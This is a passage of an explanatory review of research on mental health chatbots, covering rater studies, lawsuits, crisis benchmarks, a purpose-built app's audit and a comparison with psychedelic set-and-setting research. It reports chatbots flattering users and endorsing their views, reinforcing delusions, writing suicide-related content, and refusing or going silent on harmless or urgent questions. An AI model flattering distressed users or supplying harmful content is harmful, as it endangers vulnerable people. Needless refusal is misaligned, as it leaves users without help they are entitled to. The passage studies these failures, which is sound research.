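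People often rate chatbots' replies above therapists' replies. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, 830 people read replies to couples' problems from ChatGPT and 13 therapists. They could rarely tell which were which, and they generally rated ChatGPT's higher on principles of good therapy. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both users and therapists rated models' answers above therapists' for clarity, respect and support. The users still preferred a human therapist, and the therapists hesitated to recommend the models for anything beyond general information.

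These results are consistent with Scholich's criticism. A reader who sees only one written reply will probably prefer a full, warm answer to a short question, even if the question would be more useful over several sessions.

Readers can also miss faults that experts see. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, collected about 9,000 replies from GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. They scored how far each reply comforted the poster, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the poster's account of who was to blame. Ordinary raters noticed only 60 percent of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters both identified.

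Chi and colleagues found that a one-line instruction changed how often the model endorsed the writer's view. When told to reply as a close friend, it endorsed more and offered fewer alternatives than it did by default, and when told to reply as a therapist, it did the opposite. Both versions were more comforting than the default, and the ordinary raters found them about equally helpful. A user who asks ChatGPT to talk like a friend may therefore get more agreement and less challenge without noticing.

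## Harm in open use and how often it occurs

Nobody knows how often chatbots harm the people who confide in them. Lawsuits show that some people have died after talking to a chatbot about suicide. Tests with simulated users show how often models give poor replies, and company data show how many users seem to be in distress. None of these figures is a rate of harm, though people sometimes quote them as if they were. The tests do show that general assistants respond much better to obvious crises than they did in 2024, and that a mental health label doesn't make a chatbot safe.

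### Lawsuits and what they can prove

OpenAI, Google and other companies face lawsuits over people who killed themselves after discussing suicide with a chatbot, and the state of Florida has also sued OpenAI, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). In one of the earliest cases, a Florida mother sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot had caused his death. In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in California in August 2025, parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicidal thinking. OpenAI denies causing his death. Diel and colleagues (August 2026) describe the claims in such lawsuits as unadjudicated.

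A transcript can show what a chatbot wrote and which safeguards failed, but not what the person would have done without the chatbot. Suicidal people often look for someone to talk to, so a dangerous conversation may be a sign of the crisis, a cause of it, or both.

Some deaths would follow chatbot conversations even if chatbots had no effect. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, report about 49,000 suicides in the United States in 2023, or roughly 15 per 100,000 people. If 100 million Americans used chatbots regularly and had the average risk, about 15,000 of them would die by suicide each year, and some would leave behind chatbot conversations about suicide. If chatbots raised that risk by 1 percent, they would cause about 150 more deaths a year, and nobody could identify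 those deaths by reading the transcripts. A growing number of cases is therefore consistent with either no effect or a serious one.

Courts decide only whether a company is responsible for a particular death, which they can do without knowing how common such deaths are. Lawsuits also cover only bad outcomes, since people don't sue when a chatbot helps them. For researchers, the cases are most useful as a guide to what to test.

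### How agreement can do harm

Papers that link chatbots to delusions often cite sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like being agreed with. Suppose a user writes that coworkers are hiding messages in their emails, and the model praises the user for noticing a pattern. The user then describes more messages, now as established fact. The model computes each reply from the whole conversation, including its own earlier agreement, so it becomes more likely to agree again. A friend hearing the same story might get worried and call someone.

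Agreement can harm users with depression in a different way. A chatbot can acknowledge a feeling by saying that a user's week sounds exhausting, but if it agrees that nothing will ever improve, it endorses a false conclusion. Diel and colleagues also found an article raising the concern that constant validation may strengthen a user's identity as a patient instead of helping them recover.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, in which trained testers tried to provoke failures in one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The testers recorded sycophancy in 15 of the conversations, emotional dependency in 10 and reinforcement of psychosis in 10. Because the testers were looking for failures, these counts don't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. The results show that a model that can pass conventional single-message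 tests may still fail under sustained pressure.

### Better replies in obvious crises

In the largest test so far, Transluce had models released between May 2024 and July 2026 talk with 157 simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Many of these users were designed to be difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized patterns from real chats to make them more lifelike. Software scored each conversation for 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

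The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped the user reach another person. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Because the newer models still differ so widely, it makes little sense to call general assistants as a group safe or unsafe.

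Most of the remaining problems came from requests for practical help. Newer models still wrote stories about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user, and a few helped with farewell notes. Axios reports that models increasingly urge the user to seek support and then, in the same reply, supply the harmful content the user asked for. Older models were more likely to supply it without that advice.

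These requests are hard to judge because a novelist might make the same requests. As in Jacobson's eating disorder example, the model lacks a fact about the user that screening might have revealed.

### What the 35 percent in DistressBench means

Rein and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, measured what models leave out of their replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 short conversations. For each, they approved a checklist of what a good reply should contain, with more points for more important items. Each reply's score was the percentage of available points it earned. The typical model among the 25 tested scored 71.4 percent, and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4 percent.

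Models fully recognized the crisis in 36,337 of the scored conversations. In 12,824 of these, or 35.3 percent, they then missed at least one step toward outside help that the clinicians had asked for. It would be easy to read this as a third of people in crisis getting no referral, but that is wrong. The researchers examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 94.5 percent still offered some route to human help. Only 5.5 percent offered none, so the share of recognized crises with no route to help was about

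0.353 × 0.055 ≈ 1.9 percent.

In most of the other missed steps, the guidance was incomplete or generic. For example, a reply might give a general hotline when the clinician wanted a service suited to that person.

The typical model met 94.5 percent of the items on avoiding harmful content but only 46 percent of those on calming the situation. Scores hardly changed with urgency, from 70.0 percent for users planning to hurt themselves to 71.9 percent for users already doing so. One model returned no reply in 7.5 percent of conversations, all of which would have counted as successes on a test that rewards refusal. It failed to reply in 34.2 percent of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8 percent of those about planning suicide.

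Long replies tend to score higher because they have more chances to meet a scoring item. The model with the longest replies, typically 747 words, drops from first place to seventh after an adjustment for length. Someone in crisis may not read a reply that long. Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that the score matches clinicians' overall judgment of a reply, so a score of 71 percent shouldn't be read as 71 percent of adequate care.

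Two other tests covered more than referrals. A Nature Medicine study of 810 chatbot conversations found that the systems frequently amplified psychological vulnerabilities, according to GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026). A chatbot could, for instance, feed a user's fear of abandonment while giving the correct hotline number. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets. Several models handled explicit crises fairly reliably, but all five dealt poorly with indirect or ambiguous signs. GPT-5 nano, a small model, rarely gave harmful replies, while Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them much more often, so safety doesn't simply increase with a model's size.

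### Apps and developer interfaces

Many tests send messages through a developer interface, which other companies use to build products on a model, rather than through the app that people have on their phones. Cantor and colleagues compared the two routes in March 2026. They asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times by each route. Clinicians had previously rated how dangerous a direct answer to each question would be.

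For the most dangerous questions, the models answered directly 24.8 percent of the time through developer interfaces and 4.6 percent of the time in the apps. This difference held for Claude but was reversed for ChatGPT. Claude directly answered 289 of 600 such questions through its developer interface and none in its app, while ChatGPT answered 1 of 600 through the developer interface and 35 of 600 in the app.

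Transluce, by contrast, found that apps were not generally safer than developer interfaces, apart from their banners with crisis resources. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of products, since Transluce made its comparison with special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In Cantor's study, the app made only a small difference to ChatGPT's overall rate of direct answers, and Gemini answered slightly more often in its app. The rate fell most for Grok and Llama. Only Claude's result in Cantor's study clearly conflicts with Transluce's finding, and the length of the conversations may explain that, because an app's filter can catch a single blunt question more easily than a danger that emerges over many messages.

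### Why the results differ

The tests used different conversations and looked for different things.

| Test | Conversation | What counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Many messages from a simulated user | 14 helpful or harmful behaviors | Newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2–36% of conversations |
| Rein and colleagues | One to five messages by clinicians | Everything the clinicians wanted in a reply | Typical model earned 71% of the points |
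| Cantor and colleagues | One question | A direct answer | 4.6% in apps and 24.8% through developer interfaces, for the most dangerous questions |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | One message from a public dataset | Appropriateness, from 1 to 5 | All models weak on indirect signs |

Transluce, Rein and Cantor could score the same reply differently and all be correct. If a user asks for help with a farewell letter, for example, a chatbot might express concern, give a crisis line and write the letter. Transluce would count the letter as a failure, but the reply would earn points on Rein's checklist for the concern and the crisis line. The reply is also a direct answer by Cantor's definition, which would be a bad sign here but a good one if the user had asked how to support a suicidal friend.

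The models differ too, since a test published in late 2026 may include models from 2024, and averaging old and new ones gives a failure rate for a mixture that nobody uses. Test designers also choose how many difficult users to include. If they doubled the share of users with psychosis, a model's overall failure rate could rise even though the model hadn't changed. The tests are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how many people get a bad reply.

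Nor can tests with simulated users show how much harm supervision would prevent.

### Whether purpose-built chatbots are safer

The strongest evidence in favor of purpose-built chatbots comes from a study of Ash. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, gave Ash and three versions of GPT-5 the same four sets of prompts. Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. Their summary gives Ash a range of 0.4 to 11.27 percent on suicide and self-harm, against 29.0 to 54.4 percent for general models. Each range joins two different measurements, harmful replies and direct answers:

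| | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm | 0.4% | 12.0% | 44.0% | 29.0% |
| The same, after the user adds "This is for a presentation" | 10.0% | 13.0% | 54.0% | 23.0% |
| Direct answers to 30 questions about suicide | 11.3% | 54.4% | 67.7% | 60.2% |

The top row is good evidence for Ash, although the published range leaves out GPT-5's rate of 12 percent. When the user gave an innocent excuse, Ash's lead over GPT-5 fell to 3 points. The test also used only ten prompts on suicide and self-harm, each repeated 100 times, so the result covers few situations.

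The bottom row shows how often the chatbots directly answered the same 30 questions as in Cantor's study. Some of those questions are harmless, so the row doesn't measure harm. Stamatis and colleagues report that Ash directly answered the safest questions, such as how many people die by suicide each year, only about 5 percent of the time, while all three GPT-5 models always did. Ash answered 27 percent of the time in the next safest group, which included how to help a suicidal friend. On the six most dangerous questions, Ash and GPT-5.2 each answered 0.17 percent of the time and GPT-5 never did. Ash's main advantage was on the five next most dangerous questions, which it never answered and the GPT-5 models answered 34 to 79 percent of the time. Its low overall figure therefore reflects both useful caution and some unhelpfulness.

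Ash and the GPT-5 models passed the two remaining sets of prompts almost perfectly. Across all the prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 6.2 percent of Ash's replies were harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of GPT-5.2's. Insel cites very close figures from Slingshot, 6 and 42 percent, which probably come from this study and so shouldn't count as separate evidence.

The researchers reached the GPT-5 models through a developer interface and tested Ash without its separate safety classifier. People use neither product that way. To see how Ash performs in practice, Stamatis and colleagues also audited 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data. The audit worked in stages:

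- A language model flagged 800 conversations that might involve suicide or self-harm.
- Ash's classifier had already caught 456 of these.
- Psychologists reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80.
- In 77 of the 80, Ash itself had given the user crisis resources. In 3 it had not.

All three misses involved self-harm without signs of suicidal intent. In one, the user typed only an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the session. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline. The third user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away after the conversation.

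Ash missed 3 cases in 20,000 conversations, but most of those conversations had nothing to do with suicide, so its miss rate is better calculated from only the conversations with a real risk. If all 456 of the classifier's detections were correct, there were 536 such conversations among those flagged. Ash missed 3 of them, or about 0.6 percent, while the classifier alone would have missed 80, or 15 percent. This difference strongly supports having two independent layers of protection.

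The true number of misses could be higher, because no psychologist read the 19,200 conversations that the language model didn't flag. The audit also didn't cover delusions or mania, and it checked whether Ash gave crisis resources, not what happened to the user. Without a similar audit of ChatGPT, we can't tell whether Ash or ChatGPT is safer in real use. The Ash audit is still the most direct evidence about a purpose-built chatbot under open access, and its results are reassuring about the failure it measured.

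Other products have done worse. Scienceline (2026) describes a test of how 29 public chatbots reacted to suicidal messages. Twenty-four were meant for mental health care, and five were general assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers rated each chatbot adequate, marginal or inadequate based on whether and how it intervened. None met the full standard, according to Moen (2026) in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, an article on the website of the app veisund. This fits the earlier finding from *TrustMH-Bench* that specialized models can be worse than general ones at identifying a crisis.

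How a product is built helps explain the difference. Slingshot trained Ash's model on psychotherapy data and added a separate classifier. Many other companies build on a general model through a developer interface, and Cantor found that Claude, when accessed that way, answered almost half of the most dangerous questions. A therapy app built that way might be less safe than the general assistant it is meant to improve on, unless its makers add their own safeguards. Ash probably gives fewer harmful replies than the GPT-5 models in the study, but Transluce has since found low rates of harm in newer general models, and nobody has run the same test on Ash.

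### Distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning, which Torous cited to Congress, was about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025. The company put the share with possible signs of psychosis or mania at about 0.07 percent. If the same rates hold for the billion or more weekly users that OpenAI now counts, the numbers of people each week are

0.15 percent × 1 billion = 1.5 million with signs of suicidal planning

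0.07 percent × 1 billion = 700,000 with signs of psychosis or mania.

Some people probably belong to both groups, so adding the two numbers would count them twice. Multiplying either number by 52 would overstate the yearly total, because many of the same people come back week after week.

Diel and colleagues note that the estimates come from OpenAI's own software and that nobody outside the company has verified them. Because few users are suicidal, even a small error rate could greatly distort the estimates. If the software wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who weren't suicidal, it would produce about a million false alarms a week, equal to two-thirds of the 1.5 million. It could also miss people who only hint at what they are planning.

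Even a perfect count would measure users' distress, not whether ChatGPT harmed them. Nearly everyone who calls a suicide hotline is in distress, but that isn't evidence that the hotline caused it. Many ChatGPT users would have had the same thoughts without ChatGPT, and some may have felt better after talking. The count could rise if ChatGPT improved and people came to trust it with things they used to hide, or fall if users learned that mentioning suicide ends the conversation.

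Even a small failure rate could affect many people. In DistressBench, 1.9 percent of recognized crises got no referral to human help. At that rate, nearly 30,000 out of 1.5 million people a week would get no referral. This is only an illustration, because DistressBench's conversations are simulated and a missing referral isn't always harmful.

### What nobody has counted

Diel and colleagues searched five databases for research on how chatbots based on language models might harm mental health. They found 3,137 papers and kept 119. Their list of 22 types of harm comes from 32 of these, all conceptual articles and editorials with no data of their own. The harms include suicide, emotional dependence, privacy breaches and the sudden shutdown of a service.

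The review counts how many of the 32 articles mention each harm. Nine mention emotional dependence, for example, and one mentions damage to a patient's relationship with a therapist. These counts show which harms worry researchers, but they don't measure how often users experience them. Dependence may be far more common than damage to the relationship with a therapist, or researchers may have thought about it more.

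The remaining 87 papers cover narrower topics:

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Emotional dependence and problematic use | 36 |
| Use for mental health support | 29 |
| Relying on chatbots for thinking | 15 |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 |

In the research on dependence, which includes the most data, people with problematic chatbot use tend to have more mental health symptoms. This correlation doesn't show whether heavy use makes people worse or people who already feel bad use chatbots more. The papers on psychosis are mostly theoretical. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), Diel and colleagues concede that it remains unclear how often sycophancy, bias and false information occur or how they affect users.

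Testing a chatbot's replies cannot show whether users are harmed when the app disappears. Earkick, a purpose-built app with more than 250,000 users, disappeared from Apple's App Store in April 2026 while Common Sense Media (2026) was testing it. Some users may have switched to another app without difficulty, while others may have lost their only source of support.

Measuring the rate of harm would require following chatbot users over time, recording who got worse, and comparing their outcomes with those of similar people who didn't use a chatbot. The comparison is essential because some people get worse over any few weeks, as the UK AI Security Institute's trial showed. AI companies have the conversations and health services have the medical records, so neither can calculate the rate alone.

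## What psychedelic research found about set and setting

Since the 1960s, researchers have argued that a dose of LSD or psilocybin, the active drug in "magic mushrooms", can go well or badly depending on who takes it and where. They have fairly good evidence that screened and monitored patients rarely come to serious harm. They have much weaker evidence about which safeguards protect those patients, because they have seldom compared different safeguards in randomized trials. Arguments that apply the idea to chatbots have the same weakness.

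### Where the idea came from

According to *Constructing drug effects* (Hartogsohn, 2017), the psychologist Timothy Leary introduced the phrase "set and setting" in a 1961 conference paper while studying psilocybin at Harvard. Set meant a person's personality, mood, expectations and preparation, while setting meant the room, the company and the beliefs of the surrounding culture. Leary's group claimed that these shaped a psychedelic experience more than anything else. In the 1840s, the psychiatrist Jean Joseph Moreau, who supplied hashish to a club of Parisian writers, had already noticed that identical doses could have completely different effects, and he advised users to choose their surroundings with care.

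In the 1950s, one school of psychiatrists thought that LSD imitated madness. They gave it to hospital patients, many of whom had little choice, told them to expect a few hours of insanity, and put them through long tests under fluorescent lights. These psychiatrists reported that nobody wanted to take LSD twice. But patients who took it as an aid to psychotherapy kept asking their therapists for more. Hartogsohn thinks set and setting readily explain the difference. They probably explain some of it, but the two schools also treated different people, and a patient with a severe mental illness might have had a bad experience in any setting.

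Leary and his colleagues tried to measure the effect of surroundings by giving psilocybin to 175 people and analyzing questionnaires about 98 first experiences (*Reactions to psilocybin administered in a supportive environment*, Leary, Litwin and Metzner, 1963). The size and atmosphere of the group were important to how the experience went. The study was not a randomized trial, so people in small, friendly groups may have differed from the others in ways that also mattered.

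The psychiatrist Norman Zinberg extended the idea to other drugs. In the preface to *Drug, Set, and Setting* (Zinberg, 1984), he says he began with people who had lost control of their drug use, and then realized that nobody could explain them without also explaining the many users who kept control. The first chapter opens with Carl, a graduate student who takes heroin occasionally. Zinberg attributed much of this control to informal rules that users learn from one another about when, with whom and how much to use. On this view, a clinic is only one source of structure. People who confide in ChatGPT have had about four years to develop such rules, compared with centuries for drinkers.

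In *Human Hallucinogen Research*, Johnson, Richards and Griffiths (2008) turned these ideas into safety guidelines for a new generation of trials. They point out that the earliest academic studies ignored set and setting, and that later ones, which provided more preparation and support, reported fewer episodes of panic and paranoia. Some of the old methods were brutal, as when Smart and colleagues gave LSD to unprepared alcoholic patients in restraints in the 1960s. *A rapid narrative review of the clinical evolution of psychedelic treatment* (Kishon, Modlin and colleagues, 2024) gives the dose as 800 micrograms, which is four times the amount that Johnson and colleagues class as high.

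### A psilocybin treatment from start to finish

Modern treatment begins with screening. Under the 2008 guidelines, staff exclude anyone with a personal or family history of psychosis, or with certain other severe psychiatric disorders. They also need to know what medication a person takes. The FDA's *Psychedelic Drugs* (2023), the agency's draft guidance on trials, warns that lithium may strengthen a psychedelic's effects and that long-term use of some common antidepressants may weaken them.

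The patient then spends several hours with the people who will be in the room during the drug session. They talk about the patient's life and hopes for treatment, and about what the drug may do. They do this partly because a frightened person is more likely to accept reassurance from someone they already trust.

On the dosing day the patient swallows a capsule, often containing 25 milligrams, and lies down, usually with eyeshades and a music playlist. The effects peak after about two hours and last four to six, according to *Psychedelic Therapies for Comorbid Major Depressive Disorder and Chronic Pain* (Kazdan, Ladha and Husain, 2026). At least two monitors stay with the patient. If the patient becomes convinced at the peak that they are dying, one monitor might hold their hand and remind them that they took a drug and that the feeling will pass, while the other makes sure they don't run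 into the street. Kishon and colleagues describe the clinician's job as keeping the patient safe and following their responses, without pushing them toward any particular insight.

Over the next days and weeks, the patient and staff discuss what happened and what to do about it, a process researchers call integration. Staff also ask about lingering problems, including a rare disorder in which visual disturbances continue after the drug wears off. In Compass Pathways' trial, researchers gave 233 people with treatment-resistant depression a single dose each and followed them for 12 weeks.

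### Adverse events in trials and outside them

Serious harm has been rare in modern trials. *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment* cites a review of 16 trials of psilocybin, LSD and ayahuasca (a psychedelic drink from the Amazon) that found no serious or lasting adverse events. It adds that no modern trial of these drugs has documented a prolonged psychosis. However, in the Compass trial, which Goodwin and colleagues published in 2022, some people in every dose group had suicidal thoughts, suicidal behavior or self-injury. One of those groups got only 1 milligram, far too little for a full psychedelic experience, so participants' depression may have caused some of these events.

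Outcomes are much worse in surveys of people who take psilocybin on their own. *Ethical Issues Regarding Nonsubjective Psychedelics as Standard of Care* summarizes a survey, published by Carbonaro and colleagues in 2016, that asked nearly 2,000 people about their most difficult experience with the drug. Thirty-nine percent ranked it among the most challenging experiences of their lives. About 11 percent had put themselves or someone else at risk, 2.7 percent had needed medical attention, and 7.6 percent later sought treatment for lasting psychological symptoms.

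Everyone in the survey had already had a bad experience and was describing the worst one, so these numbers are not rates of harm per dose. If each person had taken psilocybin ten times and the other nine sessions were harmless, the 11 percent would fall to about 1 percent of sessions. Broader samples are more reassuring. *Naturally Derived Psilocybin for Therapeutic Use* reports that in the 2021 Global Drug Survey, 77.6 percent of psilocybin users had no adverse effects in the previous year, and fewer than 1 percent sought emergency treatment.

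Even a fair survey would not isolate the effect of the clinic, because clinics turn away the people at greatest risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people in every 1,000 have a hidden vulnerability that gives them a 20 percent chance of a serious reaction, and that everyone else has a 0.1 percent chance. If 1,000 people take the drug unscreened, the expected number of serious reactions is

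20 × 0.20 + 980 × 0.001 ≈ 5.

If a clinic screens out all the vulnerable people and treats 1,000 of the others, it can expect

1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

In this example, the clinic's record is five times better even though its monitors, music and preparation made no difference. Clinics also know exactly what drug and dose they are giving, unlike someone taking dried mushrooms on their own.

Monitors don't prevent fear. *Ethical Issues* cites a study in which 31 percent of people taking a psychedelic for the first time rated their fear as strong or extreme. But a monitor may keep terrified people from acting on their fear in dangerous ways. This is plausible and would explain why fear is common in clinics and injury is rare, though nobody has tested it by comparing monitored volunteers with unmonitored ones.

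Many people also seem to benefit from psychedelics outside a clinic. *Naturalistic psilocybin use is associated with persisting improvements in mental health* followed adults who planned to take psilocybin outside research, alone or with others. On average, their depression and anxiety fell and stayed lower. But 2,833 people completed the first surveys and only 657 (23 percent) completed the last, and people who had bad experiences may have been more likely to drop out. Most participants had also used psychedelics before, so they had some idea what to expect.

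Another survey covered 3,364 people who were treating themselves with LSD or psilocybin, mostly for depression or anxiety (*Investigation of self-treatment with lysergic acid diethylamide and psilocybin mushrooms*). They too reported improvement on average. About 23 percent reported negative effects, which the researchers describe as rarely severe or long lasting. According to *Naturally Derived Psilocybin*, though, 27 percent of those effects lasted a month or more. That would be

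0.23 × 0.27 ≈ 6 percent

of everyone in the survey, which is hard to call rare.

### What researchers have randomized

Trials routinely randomize participants to psilocybin or to a placebo or tiny dose, and give everyone the same preparation and the same room. These trials can show that the drug has an added effect, but not what the preparation and room contribute, because those don't vary.

Music is one of the few parts of the setting that researchers have randomized. Strickland and colleagues compared Western classical music with overtone-based music, such as gongs and chanting, in ten people taking psilocybin to quit smoking, but ten people are too few to show much. Nader (2025), in *Psychedelic minimalism*, argues that sessions might be better in silence, and describes a patient who felt the music was "suffocating" and began to make progress when it stopped. One patient's experience doesn't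 prove this, but Nader reasonably challenges a practice that most trials adopted without testing.

In place of such tests, the field relies heavily on experience. In *An international Delphi consensus for reporting of setting in psychedelic clinical trials*, Pronovost-Morgan, Greenway and colleagues (2025) asked 89 experts from 17 countries which features of the setting mattered. The experts agreed on 30, covering the physical surroundings, the dosing session, the therapy and the patient's experience. A trial that reports all 30 will be easier to compare with others. But experts who have always used two monitors and a playlist have not seen what happens without them, which limits what their experience can show about those features.

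Expectation also makes the drug's own effect very hard to measure. People can usually tell whether they have taken a psychedelic, so those on placebo may be disappointed and those on the drug may feel better because they expected to. The FDA treats expectation as a bias to remove, while supporters of set and setting regard it as part of how the treatment works. Both could be right. Trials that compare a chatbot with a waitlist have the same measurement problem, because participants know which group they are in.

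### How much therapy the drug needs

Researchers usually give psychedelics alongside a short course of therapy to reduce risk and improve results, according to Mitchell and Anderson (2023), in *Psychedelic therapies reconsidered*. Some companies want to reduce the role of therapy. MindMed removed psychotherapy from an LSD study, and Compass uses the term "psychological support". In a 2024 commentary, Goodwin, then Compass's chief medical officer, and several colleagues asked whether psilocybin must always "assist psychotherapy". The commentary drew sharp replies, including one on whether poorly assisted treatment was a growing danger.

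The case for more therapy rests on old results and clinical judgment. In the 1960s and 1970s, a group at Spring Grove in Maryland combined LSD with intensive psychotherapy for alcoholism and seemed to get better results than others. Bender, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychedelic Therapies*, say that recent psilocybin trials for alcohol use disorder show a similar pattern, but that no randomized trial has shown any form of psychological support to be superior for any disorder. They also warn that psychotherapy has its own risks, which a psychedelic may amplify.

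There is some evidence that a drug can work with little therapy. Kishon and colleagues list a placebo-controlled trial of ayahuasca for treatment-resistant depression in which staff offered the 29 participants help only as needed, and depression still improved. The trial didn't test whether fuller support would have helped more. A study could test this by giving people the drug or a control, each with full therapy or basic safety monitoring, much like the four-way chatbot trial described earlier. Bender and colleagues found that nobody had published such a study this century, and that the earlier ones, on LSD and alcoholism, had serious design flaws.

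Money affects the argument too. King & Spalding's *FDA's New Psychedelic Drug Guidance Paves a Path to Approval* (2026), a law firm's analysis, tells companies that a drug that works without mandatory psychotherapy will be simpler to distribute and qualify for broader labeling. Bender and colleagues suspect that companies have minimized therapy partly because they want quick approval.

### What the FDA recommends

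The FDA finalized its guidance on psychedelic trials in July 2026. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Clinical Trial Design for Psychedelic Drug Development* (2026), the agency says nobody has characterized what psychotherapy contributes to the results, and it suggests trial designs that would separate the effects of therapy from those of the drug. For chronic conditions such as major depression, the agency wants results at 12 weeks and considers about 12 months of follow-up most informative.

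The FDA guidance is firmer about monitoring. It says two people should observe each session: a lead monitor with graduate training and a license to practice psychotherapy, and an assistant with at least a year's experience in a licensed mental health setting. If the lead monitor isn't a physician, a physician should be able to reach the site within 15 minutes. "Should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation, as the 2023 draft explains. *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Psychedelic Drugs for Clinical Investigations* (2026), by the law firm Baker Donelson, therefore overstates the guidance when it says that the FDA "mandates" this staffing.

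The recommendation is still expensive. Some trials keep patients for eight to ten hours, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA finalises psychedelic clinical trial guidance*, so two monitors would spend 16 to 20 working hours on one patient's dose. The FDA has asked for the costliest part of the setting for safety reasons, while saying that it doesn't know whether the therapy helps. That position is defensible, because a person who can't judge danger for several hours needs someone there whether or not the therapy helps.

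### Four ways of offering a drug

Drugs that alter consciousness already reach people through very different arrangements:

| | Who can get it | Where they take it | Who is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Esketamine** | Patients with a prescription for certain kinds of depression | A certified clinic | Health staff, for at least two hours |
| **Ketamine by mail** | Patients whom a clinician approves, often by video | Home | Perhaps a friend, or staff by phone or video |
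| **Psilocybin in Oregon** | Adults over 21 who pass a safety screening, with no diagnosis needed | A licensed center | A licensed facilitator, who need not be a clinician |
| **Unsupervised psychedelics** | Anyone who can find them | Anywhere | Whomever the user chooses, or nobody |

Esketamine, a nasal spray, has the strictest rules. Patients never take it home, and staff watch them for sedation, a feeling of detachment from reality, and raised blood pressure. The FDA has approved ketamine, a close chemical relative, as an anesthetic but not for any psychiatric disorder. Clinicians may still prescribe it for depression, and pharmacies can mail it. In 2023 the agency warned about this practice and described a patient whose breathing slowed dangerously after they took ketamine outside a clinic.

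Supervised drug use doesn't have to be limited to people with a medical reason for it. In Oregon, a healthy person who is curious about psilocybin can take it under supervision, but must first meet a facilitator, and state rules exclude people who have had active psychosis or recently taken lithium. People who get ketamine by mail have a diagnosis and a prescription, but often take it with no trained person in the room.

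A chatbot service could have a diagnosis, a clinician or a schedule without having all three, though arguments about chatbots tend to treat these features as all-or-nothing. A therapy app that questions new users and then lets them use it on their own resembles ketamine by mail. A college could follow Oregon by offering a chatbot to any student who passes a short screening, with trained staff who aren't therapists checking in. But nobody has compared the four drug arrangements in a trial, and they involve different drugs and different people, so their safety records can't show which arrangement is best.

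Psilocybin may soon join esketamine as an approved drug for treatment-resistant depression. In July 2026, Compass was on track to apply for FDA approval in the last quarter of the year, according to Baker Donelson. King & Spalding's lawyers read the FDA's guidance as a sign that the agency will very likely want special safety controls after any approval. At an earlier public meeting, in September, doctors, veterans, pharmacists and therapists urged the agency to set clear standards for safety and access, according to KSL's *Experts urge FDA to set clear safety and access standards*.

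### How well the comparison fits chatbots

The comparison helps explain why one product can benefit one person and harm another. Weight-loss advice is fine for many people but dangerous for a user with an eating disorder, to use Jacobson's example. Similarly, a psychedelic that brings relief to one patient can be disastrous for someone prone to psychosis.

Bender and colleagues note that researchers have described psychedelics as "nonspecific amplifiers", meaning that they intensify whatever a person brings to the session. Psychedelics act mainly on serotonin receptors in the brain, but a sycophantic chatbot can have a similar effect by agreeing with a user's suspicion or despair. This effect is easier to test in chatbots. Chi and colleagues could change one line of instructions and compare thousands of replies, which no psychedelic researcher could do with patients, though comparing replies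 doesn't measure their effect on the people reading them.

The comparison also fits badly because an hour with a chatbot isn't a standard dose, as 25 milligrams of psilocybin is. One person may spend the hour asking about recipes and another discussing whether to go on living. Counting messages or hours, as the Therabot trial did, doesn't show what people discussed.

Psilocybin also wears off by evening, whereas a chatbot conversation has no peak that passes on its own, and the user can resume it every day for months. Eight hours of monitoring covers the whole dangerous period for a psilocybin patient but might reveal nothing wrong with a ChatGPT user, because a delusion or a dependence can take weeks to build.

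The most troublesome difference between a chatbot and a psychedelic drug is that the chatbot adapts to its user. It can remember what the user said last week and become more agreeable when challenged. In a psilocybin session, the drug alters the patient's judgment while a sober person sits with them. A chatbot partly fills both roles, because it can reinforce a frightening idea when nobody else is there to question it.

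Most chatbot users, however, aren't intoxicated. They can drive, answer the door and close the app, so there is much less reason to have two monitors present. Ordinary psychotherapy may be a closer match than psychedelics in several respects, since it is also a conversation that adapts to the patient, lasts for months and has no exact dose. Psychedelic research mainly adds the habit of asking about the person and the surroundings before blaming or praising the drug.

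Hardly anyone seems to have published a full comparison of chatbots with psychedelics. Torous's comparison of chatbots with cannabis comes close, but it covers only exclusions. Published work on chatbots and psychedelics together appears to cover only chatbots used during drug sessions.

### Chatbots as companions during drug use

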